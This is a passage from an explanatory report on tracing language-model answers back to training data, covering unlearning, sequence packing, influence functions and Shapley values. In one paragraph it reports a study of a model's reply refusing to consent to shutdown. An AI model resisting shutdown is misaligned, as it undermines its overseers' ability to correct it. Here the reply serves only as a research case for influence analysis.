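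Wu's measure covers what someone could deduce from the retained facts, not what the model deduces by itself. It tests whether the model retains the facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, but not whether the model can combine them. A person who extracts both facts can easily combine them, but a model that has to answer immediately may fail.

### Suppressed facts and removed facts

When a fact reappears after unlearning, the model may have deduced it again from related facts, in which case its answer depends on the documents about those facts. But unlearning may also have only suppressed the fact without removing it from the weights. The answer then still depends on the documents that stated the fact, even though the developer believes they no longer affect the model.

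Multi-hop questions can reveal either case, depending on their route. A question about the Weasleys' parents goes around the deleted fact. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the questions go through it. The researchers mention a model that could no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but could still name the continent of his country. Unless the model had learned the continent separately, it must have retained the nationality in some form. They measured forgetting as

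forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning).

One method scored 63.5% on Llama 3.1 8B for ordinary chains of facts but only 27.6% for questions that required reasoning backwards from a denied consequence. Chains did not always expose more than direct questions. Forget quality was lower for chains in ten of the 18 combinations of model and method, and higher in the other eight.

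Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts or only suppresses them. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on some of those facts and tested it on the others. The year of one event reveals almost nothing about the year of another, so retraining should not teach the model the tested facts, but it can undo a general suppression of such answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, so most of the information had apparently stayed in the weights.

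Because the retraining facts and the test facts are independent, a model can't deduce the test facts from the retraining facts. With real events, though, it might still get help from other knowledge it has kept, such as who was president at the time. Deeb and Roger therefore also used random birthdays for invented people, which can't be deduced. After retraining, a model that had never learned these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on multiple-choice questions about them. For models that had learned the birthdays in fine-tuning and then unlearned them, recovery was high with one unlearning method but below 35% with two others. Fine-tuned facts may be easier to remove than pretrained ones, so tests on invented facts, including those by Wu and colleagues, could make unlearning look more thorough than it is for pretrained knowledge. A failed recovery also doesn't prove that the facts were removed,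 because each fact might be hidden in the model in a different way.

Fast relearning is weaker evidence of suppressed knowledge than it seems. Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion weights after removing 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language, from its training data. When they restored the full data, the model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the text that a model trained on unfiltered data had needed to reach the same accuracy. The model had hardly any suppressed knowledge of Rust to recover, but it had learned a great deal about programming in general.

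In the chess experiments, models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much text to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it. The difference was even clearer when training resumed on text without any such replies. Within 12 training steps, the models that had unlearned the skill through gradient ascent gave legal escapes 81% to 91% of the probability they divided between legal escapes and moves that left the king exposed. In the models that had never learned it, that share changed by less than 3 percentage points.

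## Which documents a model reads together during training

Developers store a corpus as documents of very different lengths, but they train a model on sequences of one fixed length. The software that turns documents into sequences can cut an article between two related sentences, which puts their facts in different sequences. It can also put facts from unrelated articles in the same sequence.

### From documents to sequences

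The usual procedure joins all the documents end to end, with a marker token after each, and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. This leaves no blank space in the sequences, but it splits many documents that would have fitted whole. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with sequences of 8 tokens and five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Joining and cutting produces four sequences and splits the first three documents, although only the first is too long for one sequence.

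Their alternative, Best-fit Packing, cuts only documents longer than a sequence, then combines pieces that fit together in one. Here it makes one sequence from the first 8 tokens of the long document and another from the 7-token document. It then pairs the long document's remaining 6 tokens with the 2-token document, and the 5-token document with the 3-token one, which also gives four sequences in total. On a web corpus of about a billion documents, with sequences of 2,048 tokens, the method needed only 0.0024% more sequences than the usual procedure.

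A cut can stop a model from learning a fact even though every word of it remains in the training data. Ding's team give the example of a sentence that names a conference, ICML 2024, then gives its dates and its venue, Vienna. If the cut falls before the venue, the model never has to predict "Vienna" from text that names the conference. A search of the stored documents would still return the sentence as a possible source.

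When several documents share a sequence, developers also have to decide whether attention may cross the boundaries between them. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) treats this as a separate decision from which documents to pack together. The attention mask, a rule for which earlier tokens each token can use, puts the decision into effect. Suppose the current document starts at position s in the sequence. With ordinary causal masking, the model predicts the token at position t from everything before it in the sequence:

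p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

With intra-document masking, it uses only the earlier tokens of the same document:

p(xₜ | xₛ, …, xₜ₋₁).

*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) described causal masking across documents as standard practice. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) had already blocked attention between documents for BERT, an earlier type of language model, and found that training went much worse without adjusted masks and positions. Later developers have often blocked it too. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean-English model, describes adopting intra-document masking after it averaged 44.5% on a set of tests, against 43.4% for causal masking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes attention that stays within each document. Practice still varies, so an investigator can't assume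 either setting.

### Documents A and B in one sequence

Suppose the software happens to put Nadia's profile (document A) immediately before the encyclopedia article about Scala (document B). With intra-document masking, training on B raises

log p("Martin Odersky" | "The creator of Scala is"),

as it would if A were in a different sequence. With causal masking, it raises

log p("Martin Odersky" | "Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala. The creator of Scala is").

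The update can then link Nadia directly to Odersky, as probably happened with Russ and Showing when one document contained both facts. This works only if A comes before B.

If a billion documents are packed at random, about four to a sequence, the chance that A and B share a sequence is a few in a billion. Even if a thousand pages name Scala's creator, the chance that A shares a sequence with at least one of them is a few in a million. Related documents are more likely to share a sequence when the corpus is small, when sequences are very long, or when the model trains on the data many times in new arrangements. They are most likely to do so when the software groups them on purpose.

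### Packing related articles

In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when related articles share a training sequence. They further trained small open models on the Wikipedia articles used in two sets of multi-document questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each question comes with a list of the articles needed to answer it and similar but unhelpful ones. The researchers packed articles from the same list together, allowed attention between them, and repacked them for every epoch (pass through the data). They then fine-tuned the models on example questions and tested them on others without supplying the articles.

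Llama 3.2 3B answered 56.7% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with one article per sequence, 67.5% with six, and 62.6% with ten. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, six articles per sequence raised its accuracy from 62.3% to 79.2%.

Prato's team call this latent multi-hop reasoning, but the models wrote out the titles and text of the articles they recalled before answering. The experiment therefore tests closed-book recall (answering from memory), not whether a model can join facts in a single forward pass. Some of the gain probably came from more accurate recall. When Llama 3.2 3B named a correct HotpotQA article, it got the article's text wrong 31% of the time after training on single articles, 14% after training on pairs, and 44% after training on ten articles per sequence.

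To find out why packing helped, the researchers varied the training of another model, Gemma 2 2B. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA.

| Articles in each sequence | Attention between articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One | | 58.6% |
| Two, in new pairs each epoch | Allowed | 63.7% |
| Two, in new pairs each epoch | Blocked | 61.2% |
| Two, in the same pairs but reordered each epoch | Allowed | 61.2% |
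| Two, in the same pairs and the same order | Allowed | 57.0% |

Most of the benefit of packing two articles into each sequence depended on attention between the articles. The third row suggests that half of the gain survived without it, but part of that gain came from doubling the number of articles in each training batch. Single-article training with equally many articles per batch reached 60.1%, so packing itself added 3.7 percentage points with attention between articles and 1.1 without it. In a second comparison with larger batches, the gains were 6.6 and 1.1 points.

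Keeping the same pairs in the same order was worse than not packing at all. If one article always follows another, the model can use the first as a clue to the second and may then recall the second less well on its own. Changing the neighbours makes them less reliable clues. Repeated neighbours may also explain part of the fall in accuracy with ten articles per sequence. HotpotQA usually lists ten articles per question, so a pack of ten would contain the same articles in every epoch, and only their order could change.

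Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, that attention between documents lowered accuracy. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights from scratch and tested them from memory on factual questions. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, the model trained with attention blocked between documents correctly answered 6.9% of the questions in Natural Questions and 15.1% of those in TriviaQA. A model trained on randomly packed documents with attention allowed between them scored 5.1% and 10.9%. Packing similar documents together raised those scores only slightly, to 5.4% and 11.1%.

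The two results are probably compatible. Prato's team used HotpotQA's lists of which articles belong together, repeatedly changed the arrangement, and asked questions that needed more than one article. Zhao's team grouped documents by the words they shared and removed each one from the pool after packing it. Cross-document attention seems to help a model remember facts when neighbouring documents are closely related and keep changing, and to distract it otherwise. As Prato's team acknowledge, ordinary pretraining has no such lists, so their gains show that packing can help but not that it usually does.

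The arrangement of related text can affect how well a model performs, even when the text stays the same. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with cross-document attention, on 164,000 web documents and 32 machine-written rephrasings of each. When they shuffled the rephrasings, the model did as well as if it had been trained on 1.48 times as much real text. When they joined all the versions of each document into one long text, the figure rose to 1.64. Part of this improvement came from longer training, which the joined texts allowed.

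### Linking documents on purpose

Earlier researchers had put related documents together, hoping models would learn the connections between them. *LinkBERT* (Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang, 2022) used hyperlinks to choose the pairs. For example, Wikipedia's article on the Tidal Basin in Washington mentions the National Cherry Blossom Festival, and the festival's article mentions Japanese cherry trees. Together, the articles imply that there are Japanese cherry trees at the Tidal Basin. On HotpotQA, the smallest model's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, rose from 49.8 to 54.6 with linked pairs but stayed at 49.8 with random pairs.

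*In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to 235 million web documents. The software connected each document to similar ones, found a path that visited every document once, and cut the path into sequences. A model with 7 billion weights trained on these sequences scored 21.9 on HotpotQA instead of 10.5.

In both HotpotQA tests, however, the models were given the relevant documents. When Shi, Min and colleagues asked questions without supplying any text, accuracy stayed at 17.0% on Natural Questions and fell from 49.3% to 48.0% on TriviaQA. Their method taught the model to use neighbouring text, but there is little sign that it helped the model recall more facts.

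A developer can also have a language model write new documents that state the connections. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) did this with EntiGraph, which lists the entities in a source text and prompts a model to describe how pairs and triplets of them are related. From 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens, GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens of synthetic text. Training on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the sources from 39.5% to 56.2% when it answered without access to them. Training on the original texts alone lowered its accuracy. The original model reached 60.4% when a search tool supplied relevant passages.

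To explain the gain, the EntiGraph team proposed a simple mathematical model in which a language model knows only the relations that its training text states. If the sources connect A with B and B with C, the language model knows nothing about A and C until a synthetic document states that connection too. After t synthetic documents, the share of all pairs that it knows is approximately

p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ).

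Here p is the share of pairs that the sources state directly, and C depends on the number of pairs connected by a chain of stated relations. The weights μ(k) divide the pairs into groups, and aₖ is the rate at which new documents fill in the pairs in group k. Progress slows as the remaining pairs become harder to reach and stops when every deducible connection has been written down. The formula closely fitted the measured accuracies, but other explanations could produce a similar curve.

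Models may instead benefit more from the variety of the synthetic text than from the connections it states. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), which has a model choose its own ways of studying a document, suggests that variety explains the method's success. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with simple rephrasing and found that all three levelled off below the accuracy of a search tool. Mixing one of them with synthetic questions and answers raised accuracy to 67.0%, slightly above the search tool. Even practice questions about unrelated medical records helped, so part of the benefit came from learning how to recall facts.

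EntiGraph connects entities within one source document at a time. In *Synthesize-on-Graph*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) combined passages from different documents that mentioned the same entities, and had a model write a narrative joining them. Training on the resulting text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions about several news articles from 55.3% to 74.1%, while EntiGraph's gains levelled off once there was about 1.5 times as much synthetic text as source text. The narratives came with practice questions and worked answers, which may account for some of the difference.

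This approach can also work at the scale of pretraining. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, trained a model to write one document of a related pair from the other, then used it to produce 75 billion tokens of new text from 10 billion tokens of real text. Adding the new text gave a model with 3 billion weights 42% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given. But an automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents, compared with 1.8% of real ones. In a larger run, the error rate for synthetic documents fell to 8.7%.

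Synthetic text complicates tracing even when it is accurate. If a model wrote "Martin Odersky created Nadia's favourite programming language" after seeing documents A and B, that sentence would support the answer by itself. A search limited to the original web pages would miss it, and an investigator who found it in the synthetic text would still have to trace it back to A and B. If the sentence were false, the error might come from the model that wrote it and not from either document.

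### Records that reveal a connection

Cross-document attention can also cause a model trained to name its sources to name the wrong ones. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each invented document an identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", and trained models to give the right identifier with each answer. In initial experiments, attention crossed document boundaries, and the models linked identifiers to facts from other documents in the same sequence. The researchers write that this severely hurt attribution, though they give no figures, and they blocked such attention in all later experiments. In Nadia's case, a model could learn to cite the encyclopedia article for a fact that appeared only in her profile.

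Investigators using methods that work from outside the model can make a related mistake. To estimate B's influence, they might take B from the stored corpus and compute its gradient alone. If A preceded B in training and attention crossed the boundary, this gradient differs from the one that changed the model. The calculation leaves out Nadia's name, so it misses any direct link between her and Odersky that arose because the training pipeline joined the two corpus documents.

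Removing a document can also change how the remaining documents are divided into sequences. If the software joins documents end to end, deleting document A moves every later cut in the stream. This may split some facts between sequences and reunite others that were split. To measure the effect of A's content alone, an investigator would have to keep the rest of the arrangement fixed, for example by replacing A with neutral text of the same length.

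To find connections of this kind, an investigator needs records of:

- which pieces of which documents were in each sequence, and in what order, for every epoch
- where the software cut long documents and where it marked the boundaries between documents
- which attention mask the developer used at each stage of training, and whether token positions restarted at each boundary
- which source documents, instructions and model produced each piece of synthetic text

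A developer can keep a record of packing without storing a huge list. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes software that always selects the same documents when given the same source, epoch and random seed (the number that starts a random process). If a developer made packing repeatable in the same way and kept the corpus, code and seeds, an investigator could rebuild any sequence. The mask is the best record to check first. If attention never crossed a document boundary, sharing a sequence could not have linked A and B, so the investigator can ignore the packing order when looking for such a link.

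## What matching one document at a time finds and misses

When documents A and B are in separate training sequences, as they usually are in a large corpus, an investigator has to find each of them among millions or billions of others. Most tools score every document against the question and answer, then return the highest-scoring ones. Some tools compare only the texts, while others use the trained model's weights to estimate each document's influence.

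### Searching by words and by meaning

BM25 scores a document d by the words it shares with a query q. In its standard form, the score is

score(q, d) = Σ_w idf(w) · n(k + 1) / [n + k(1 − b + b|d|/avg)],

where the sum covers the words of the query and n is the number of times word w occurs in the document. The weight idf(w) is large for words that few documents contain, so "Odersky" counts for much more than "the". The fraction grows with n but levels off, so a page that repeats "Odersky" fifty times scores little more than one that uses it ten times. The ratio |d|/avg compares the document's length with the average and lowers the scores of long documents. The constants k and b set the strength of these two adjustments.

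Suppose the query is "The creator of Nadia's favourite programming language is Martin Odersky", which combines the question with the answer. Document A shares "Nadia's", "favourite", "programming" and "language" with it, and document B shares "creator", "Martin" and "Odersky", so BM25 may rank both fairly high. But BM25 doesn't count "Scala", the word that connects them, because the query doesn't contain it. A page that calls Martin Odersky a creator of the Pizza programming language shares more words with the query than B does and could rank above it. An investigator who checks the results one by one for a page that states the answer will reject both A and B. OLMoTrace can't use "Scala" either, since the model's reply doesn't contain it.

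Embedding similarity can find a document even when its wording differs from the query's. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the query's embedding u and the document's embedding v:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

If A read "Nadia likes coding in Scala best", it would share few words with the query, but an embedding search might still rank it highly. However, the search compares each document with the query separately, so B doesn't score higher for supplying the fact that A lacks. Thousands of pages about people who created programming languages may resemble the query as closely as B does.

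### How an influence function scores a document

An influence function starts from a small imagined change to training. Suppose the developer gives the loss on document z a little extra weight. The model's weights θ would settle in a slightly different place, and its behaviour f would change too. Calculus gives the rate of this change without any retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write it as

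influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

If f is the log probability of the answer, a positive score means that more weight on z makes the answer more likely.

The first factor, ∇f(θ), is the query gradient. For each weight in the model, it gives the rate at which f rises as that weight increases. For Nadia's question, the rates should be large for weights that help the model get from Nadia to Scala and from Scala to Odersky. The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the document gradient, which gives the same rates for the loss on z. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss.

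The inverse of the Hessian, H, is between them. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves as the weights move. In directions where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the corpus strongly constrains the weights, so one more copy of z barely changes them. The inverse therefore reduces the influence of z in those directions and increases it where the loss is flatter.

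A made-up model with two weights shows how the factors combine. The model uses the first weight to recall Nadia's favourite language and the second to recall Scala's creator. Increasing either weight raises the log probability of "Martin Odersky" at a rate of 2, so the query gradient is (2, 2). Training on A pushes up only the first weight and training on B only the second, so −∇L is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Let the curvature be 1 for the first weight and 20 for the second, because many other pages name Scala's creator. Then

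influence(A) = 2 × 1/1 = 2 and influence(B) = 2 × 1/20 = 0.1.

Both documents therefore get positive scores, though B's is small because of those other pages.

A real model has too many weights for this calculation. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries. Grosse's team used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and breaks that layer's part of the Hessian into much smaller tables. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, though they considered only the weights in the MLPs and searched only a fraction of the training data.

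The formula also describes only small changes around the finished model. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of a new circuit. The small models that grokked seem to have built their second lookup for two-hop answers through such a change. A document that was essential for learning to join facts could therefore score close to zero when the formula is applied to the finished model.

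Influence also depends on word order. In experiments by Grosse's team, a training sequence had significant influence only when the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. If B were worded "Martin Odersky created Scala", its influence on Nadia's question would probably be close to zero, though its BM25 score would hardly change. That low estimate may be accurate, since training on a statement in one direction generally fails to teach a model the reverse.

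### TrackStar on 365 million passages

Chang and colleagues' TrackStar adapts this approach to a whole pretraining corpus. It computes the gradient for each passage, divides every entry by that entry's typical size, and uses random projection to reduce the billions of entries to 65,536. A correction based on the gradients of many examples replaces the inverse Hessian and also reduces the weight of whatever the test questions have in common, such as their phrasing. Finally, TrackStar scales each gradient to length 1 so that long passages with large gradients don't dominate the results. A passage's score for a query is the dot product of their processed gradients.

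The candidates in the Wikipedia experiment were short sentences from a single source. Chang and colleagues also searched all 365 million passages of C4, the web corpus they had trained their 8-billion-parameter model on. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes. The table shows averages for the same 5,415 facts. Another language model judged whether each passage stated the fact, and a manual check suggested that this model was wrong in about one case in eight.

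| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of the first passage that states the fact | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability after one extra training step on a top-ten passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, an embedding model | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding supporting passages, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's prediction two and a half times as much as BM25's. The last column may favour TrackStar somewhat, because it measures the effect of an extra training step, which is a gradient update, and TrackStar compares gradients. But comparing gradients doesn't guarantee a good result, since a simpler method that did so without scaling them to length 1 achieved a rise of only 0.04%.

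TrackStar's top passages often contained part of the relevant information. For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% contained at least part of one entity's name. Across all the facts, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. Such passages could make the model more likely to give that name as an answer in general, without teaching it anything about the subject of the question.

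The model may also guess from names. It correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The researchers suggest that the model might associate the first name with the country. This passage would probably count as a mistake in a search for text that supports the answer, although it could help explain how the model reached it.

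Passages that state the fact became less common again among the highest-scoring passages when the fact appeared more than 10,000 times. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to faulty questions, but also suggest that the model learned these facts so early that their gradients had become very small by the end of training. If so, B could receive a low score because the model learned who created Scala early in training.

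The case most like Nadia's is the question about a man's native language. The top passage supplied the first hop, that he was born in Amsterdam. But one example can't show that TrackStar reliably finds first hops. The passage also mentioned ancestors from the Netherlands, and it contained the man's long, unusual name, Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, so it might have ranked first for any question about him.

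### Influence from abstract and procedural text

Passages can also influence an answer without naming anything in it. Grosse's team studied a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with its crew, and the second described a man struggling to survive in the desert.

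The researchers also translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that the English sequences that had influenced the original also influenced the translations, and that this effect was much stronger in larger models. A search for shared words could not have found these connections.

For simple factual sentences, such as "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the 100 most influential sequences often contained the necessary information at every model size. The shift towards abstract influence is therefore clearest for long replies that no single fact determines.

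Answers to multi-step questions may depend more on documents that demonstrate a method. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much 5 million documents influenced two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they compared 40 factual questions with 40 mathematical ones. One mathematical question was (7 − 4) × 7, which the model answered in written steps.

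For factual questions, at least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the researchers also looked for documents that each contained one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. They found a complete set of steps for only two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search of the remaining documents found answers to individual steps that had not ranked in the top 500, so a lack of such documents doesn't fully explain the result.

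The influential documents more often explained how to solve a problem. Pages that gave the formula for the slope of a line between two points, or implemented it in code, were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such pattern.

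If two-hop questions work similarly, an influence search on Nadia's question might find pages that show how to get from a favourite thing to its creator. The comparison is imperfect because the models in this study wrote out their steps, and because web pages probably don't explain how to join facts as explicitly as a formula sets out a calculation. The study also covered only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data. Ruis and colleagues say the most influential documents for the mathematical questions could have been outside their sample, though they think this is unlikely.

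### Tests that reduce word overlap

Much of BM25's success at finding support may come from the tests, because a factual question usually shares names with the passages that answer it. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared an older test of this kind with one where shared words help less. For the second test, they replaced certain answers in the training data, such as changing Italy to Canada in a statement about where caciocavallo cheese was created. After fine-tuning, the models sometimes made the same substitution for facts that were not in this data, such as answering "Canada" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died. Each method then had to find the altered examples behind the wrong answer.

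No example stated that Ferrero died in Canada, so this test is closer to Nadia's case than a search for a stated fact is. The researchers also removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, retrained the model and counted how many of the wrong answers remained. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. LESS is a gradient method designed to choose fine-tuning data.

| Method | Older test: relevant examples ranked in the top 50 | New test: relevant examples ranked in the top 50 | New test: wrong answers left after removal |
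|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 86.6% | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of the model's hidden states | 37.0% | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 25.7% | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 3.6% | 49.1% | 23.0% |

BM25 fell from first place to last when word overlap became less useful. Gradient similarity found no more of the altered examples than hidden-state similarity (a form of embedding similarity), but removing the examples that gradient similarity ranked highest almost eliminated the errors. This advantage was less consistent in smaller models. In Pythia 1B, 12.7% of the wrong answers remained after removal with gradient similarity and 13.3% with hidden-state similarity. Jiao and colleagues did not test random removals in this comparison, so retraining itself could explain some of the improvement for every method.

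In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well text search works on indirect questions. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects, trained nine existing models on them and asked short questions about each article. They also created paraphrases, which counted as correct sources, and decoys, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but deleted or changed the facts needed to answer the questions.

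For plain questions, the best of 11 standard search methods placed a correct source in its top ten 55.7% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the questions to be indirect or to require several hops, the rate fell to 12.0%. Their own ranking model, trained to tell sources from decoys, reached 77.2% on plain questions but only 17.7% on the rewritten ones. Wrong answers may explain some of the drop, because a model that answers an indirect question wrongly may leave out the fact needed to find the source.

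The experiment didn't include influence functions, so it doesn't show whether they would work better. It was easier than Nadia's case in one respect, because finding any one correct source in the top ten counted as a success. If a method had an independent 55.7% chance of finding each of two necessary documents, it would find both only 31% of the time.

### Real influence or estimation error

Some passages that TrackStar ranked highly don't state the fact. They may have influenced the model in ways people would not expect, or TrackStar may have ranked them highly by mistake. Some clearly look like mistakes. For example, when the model correctly answered that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, TrackStar's top passage advertised a podcast about 1990s nostalgia.

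Such errors become more serious as the number of candidates grows. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an earlier gradient method, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 on a set with 300 distractors for each fact, but 0.001 with 19.6 million candidate sentences. Grosse's team usually excluded sequences whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens because they often seemed irrelevant, but could not tell whether they were errors. *DebugLM* (2026), which instead trains models to report where their knowledge came from, says that influence estimates become unstable when training has several stages with different data and goals.

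Correcting the estimates brings influence closer to support. In the test on Wikipedia sentences, the corrections that turned a basic gradient comparison into TrackStar raised mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.365 and the effect of an extra training step from 0.35% to 0.90%. So part of the apparent gap between influence and support in earlier methods probably came from noise in the estimates.

But noise can't account for the whole gap. In the older test used by Jiao's team, LESS placed only 3.6% of the examples that stated a fact in its top 50. Yet when the researchers removed LESS's top ten examples and retrained Llama 3.1 8B, the model answered 29.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.3% after they removed BM25's top ten. LESS's top examples affected the model's accuracy more, even though few of them could have stated the facts. Similarly, when Ruis's team fine-tuned a model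 to reason and answer questions about texts, removing the examples with the highest estimated influence lowered its accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

These removals involved fine-tuning data and would be hard to repeat for a full pretraining corpus. The evidence supports taking a ranked list seriously as a whole, but any one passage could still be there by mistake. An investigator relying on a particular passage should check it separately, for example with an extra training step.

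Influence and support moved closer together as Chang and colleagues' models improved. They suggest this happened because more capable models learn facts more from passages that state them. Better models might also have gradients that are easier to compare, which would improve the estimates without any change in how the models learn. Ruis's team found a lower share of answers for their larger model, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the trend, because the factual questions they gave that model were more obscure.

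Even if the trend continues, it applies only to facts that some passage states. No passage states the answer to Nadia's question, so influence would not converge on a single passage even with a better model and a better estimator. At best, they would give high scores to A, B and perhaps the documents from which the model learned to combine facts.

### How many documents matter

A ranked list of ten or 50 documents is useful only if a small number of documents did most of the work. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, identify this as an unstated assumption behind most attribution research. They drop it and measure how much training text lies near a question, using the formula

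density(q) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(xᵢ, q),

where xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th piece of training text and K is larger the closer that embedding is to the question's. A question can have a high density because of one exact copy or because of many loosely similar texts.

When the researchers added paraphrases and exact copies of exam questions to a model's fine-tuning data, density rose and predicted the improvement in accuracy. A model with 6.9 billion weights predicted a text better when the text was closer to its thousand nearest segments in a pretraining corpus of 3.5 billion short segments. The effect was small, and density measured against randomly chosen segments showed a weak trend in the opposite direction.

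This approach doesn't require choosing a few responsible documents, but it still relies on similarity to the question. Nadia's question might have few close neighbours in the corpus even if the model had learned both facts. An investigator also can't use density to decide which documents to inspect.

Influence estimates suggest that the assumption of a small set is only partly true. In the 22-billion-weight model that Grosse's team examined, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question. But the team scanned at least 10 million sequences in most experiments, and 1% of 10 million is still 100,000. The individual effects were also small. For the sentence about inflation, the 52-billion-weight model's top sequence had an influence of 0.055, so another copy of it would increase the answer's probability by about 6% (a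 factor of e^0.055).

MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility in image generators, "attribution decay", in which the connection between an image and particular training data disappears in models trained on large datasets. One of the researchers' examples, reproduced in Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026), comes from a model trained on the work of 744 artists. It compares an image with the versions the model would have produced if each artist in turn had been left out. Because this comparison measures each artist's influence separately, it can miss the effect of artists whose works are redundant.

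## Measuring the joint effect of several documents

To measure the joint effect of documents A and B on a model's answer about Nadia, researchers would have to train models on every combination of the two. Suppose, in a made-up experiment, that A is the only page in a corpus that says Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala, and B is the only page that names Scala's creator. Researchers train many models on each of four versions of the corpus: the full corpus, one without A, one without B and one without either. They then average the probability that the models in each set give to "Martin Odersky".

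| Documents in the corpus | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| A only | 0.02 |
| B only | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.60 |

B helps slightly on its own because it makes Odersky a more likely guess for any question about who created a language. Removing A from the full corpus lowers the probability by 0.55, and removing B lowers it by 0.58. The two drops add up to 1.13, almost twice the 0.58 that the documents contribute together.

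### Interactions and Shapley values

Let v(S) be the probability after training with the documents in S. The interaction between A and B is the part of their joint gain that the separate gains leave unexplained:

v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither) = 0.60 − 0.02 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.55.

A positive interaction means that the documents are complementary, and a negative one that they are redundant. Whether the interaction is positive can depend on the scale. If the probability were 0.02 with neither document, 0.10 with only A, 0.12 with only B and 0.60 with both, the interaction would be 0.40 on the probability scale. On a logarithmic scale it would be zero, because A would multiply the probability by five with or without B. In Nadia's case the interaction is positive on both scales.

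The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a joint gain among its contributors. Each document's value is the average amount it adds to the probability across every possible order of adding the documents. A adds nothing if it comes first and 0.55 if it comes second, so its value is 0.275. B adds 0.03 if it comes first and 0.58 if it comes second, so its value is 0.305. The two values sum to the joint gain of 0.58. A's value is not the effect of removing A, which would lower the probability by 0.55 if B is present and by 0 if B is absent.

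Now suppose that the corpus also contains A′, an exact copy of A, and that the model learns nothing more from the second copy. The probability with all three documents is still 0.60.

| | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing only this document | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
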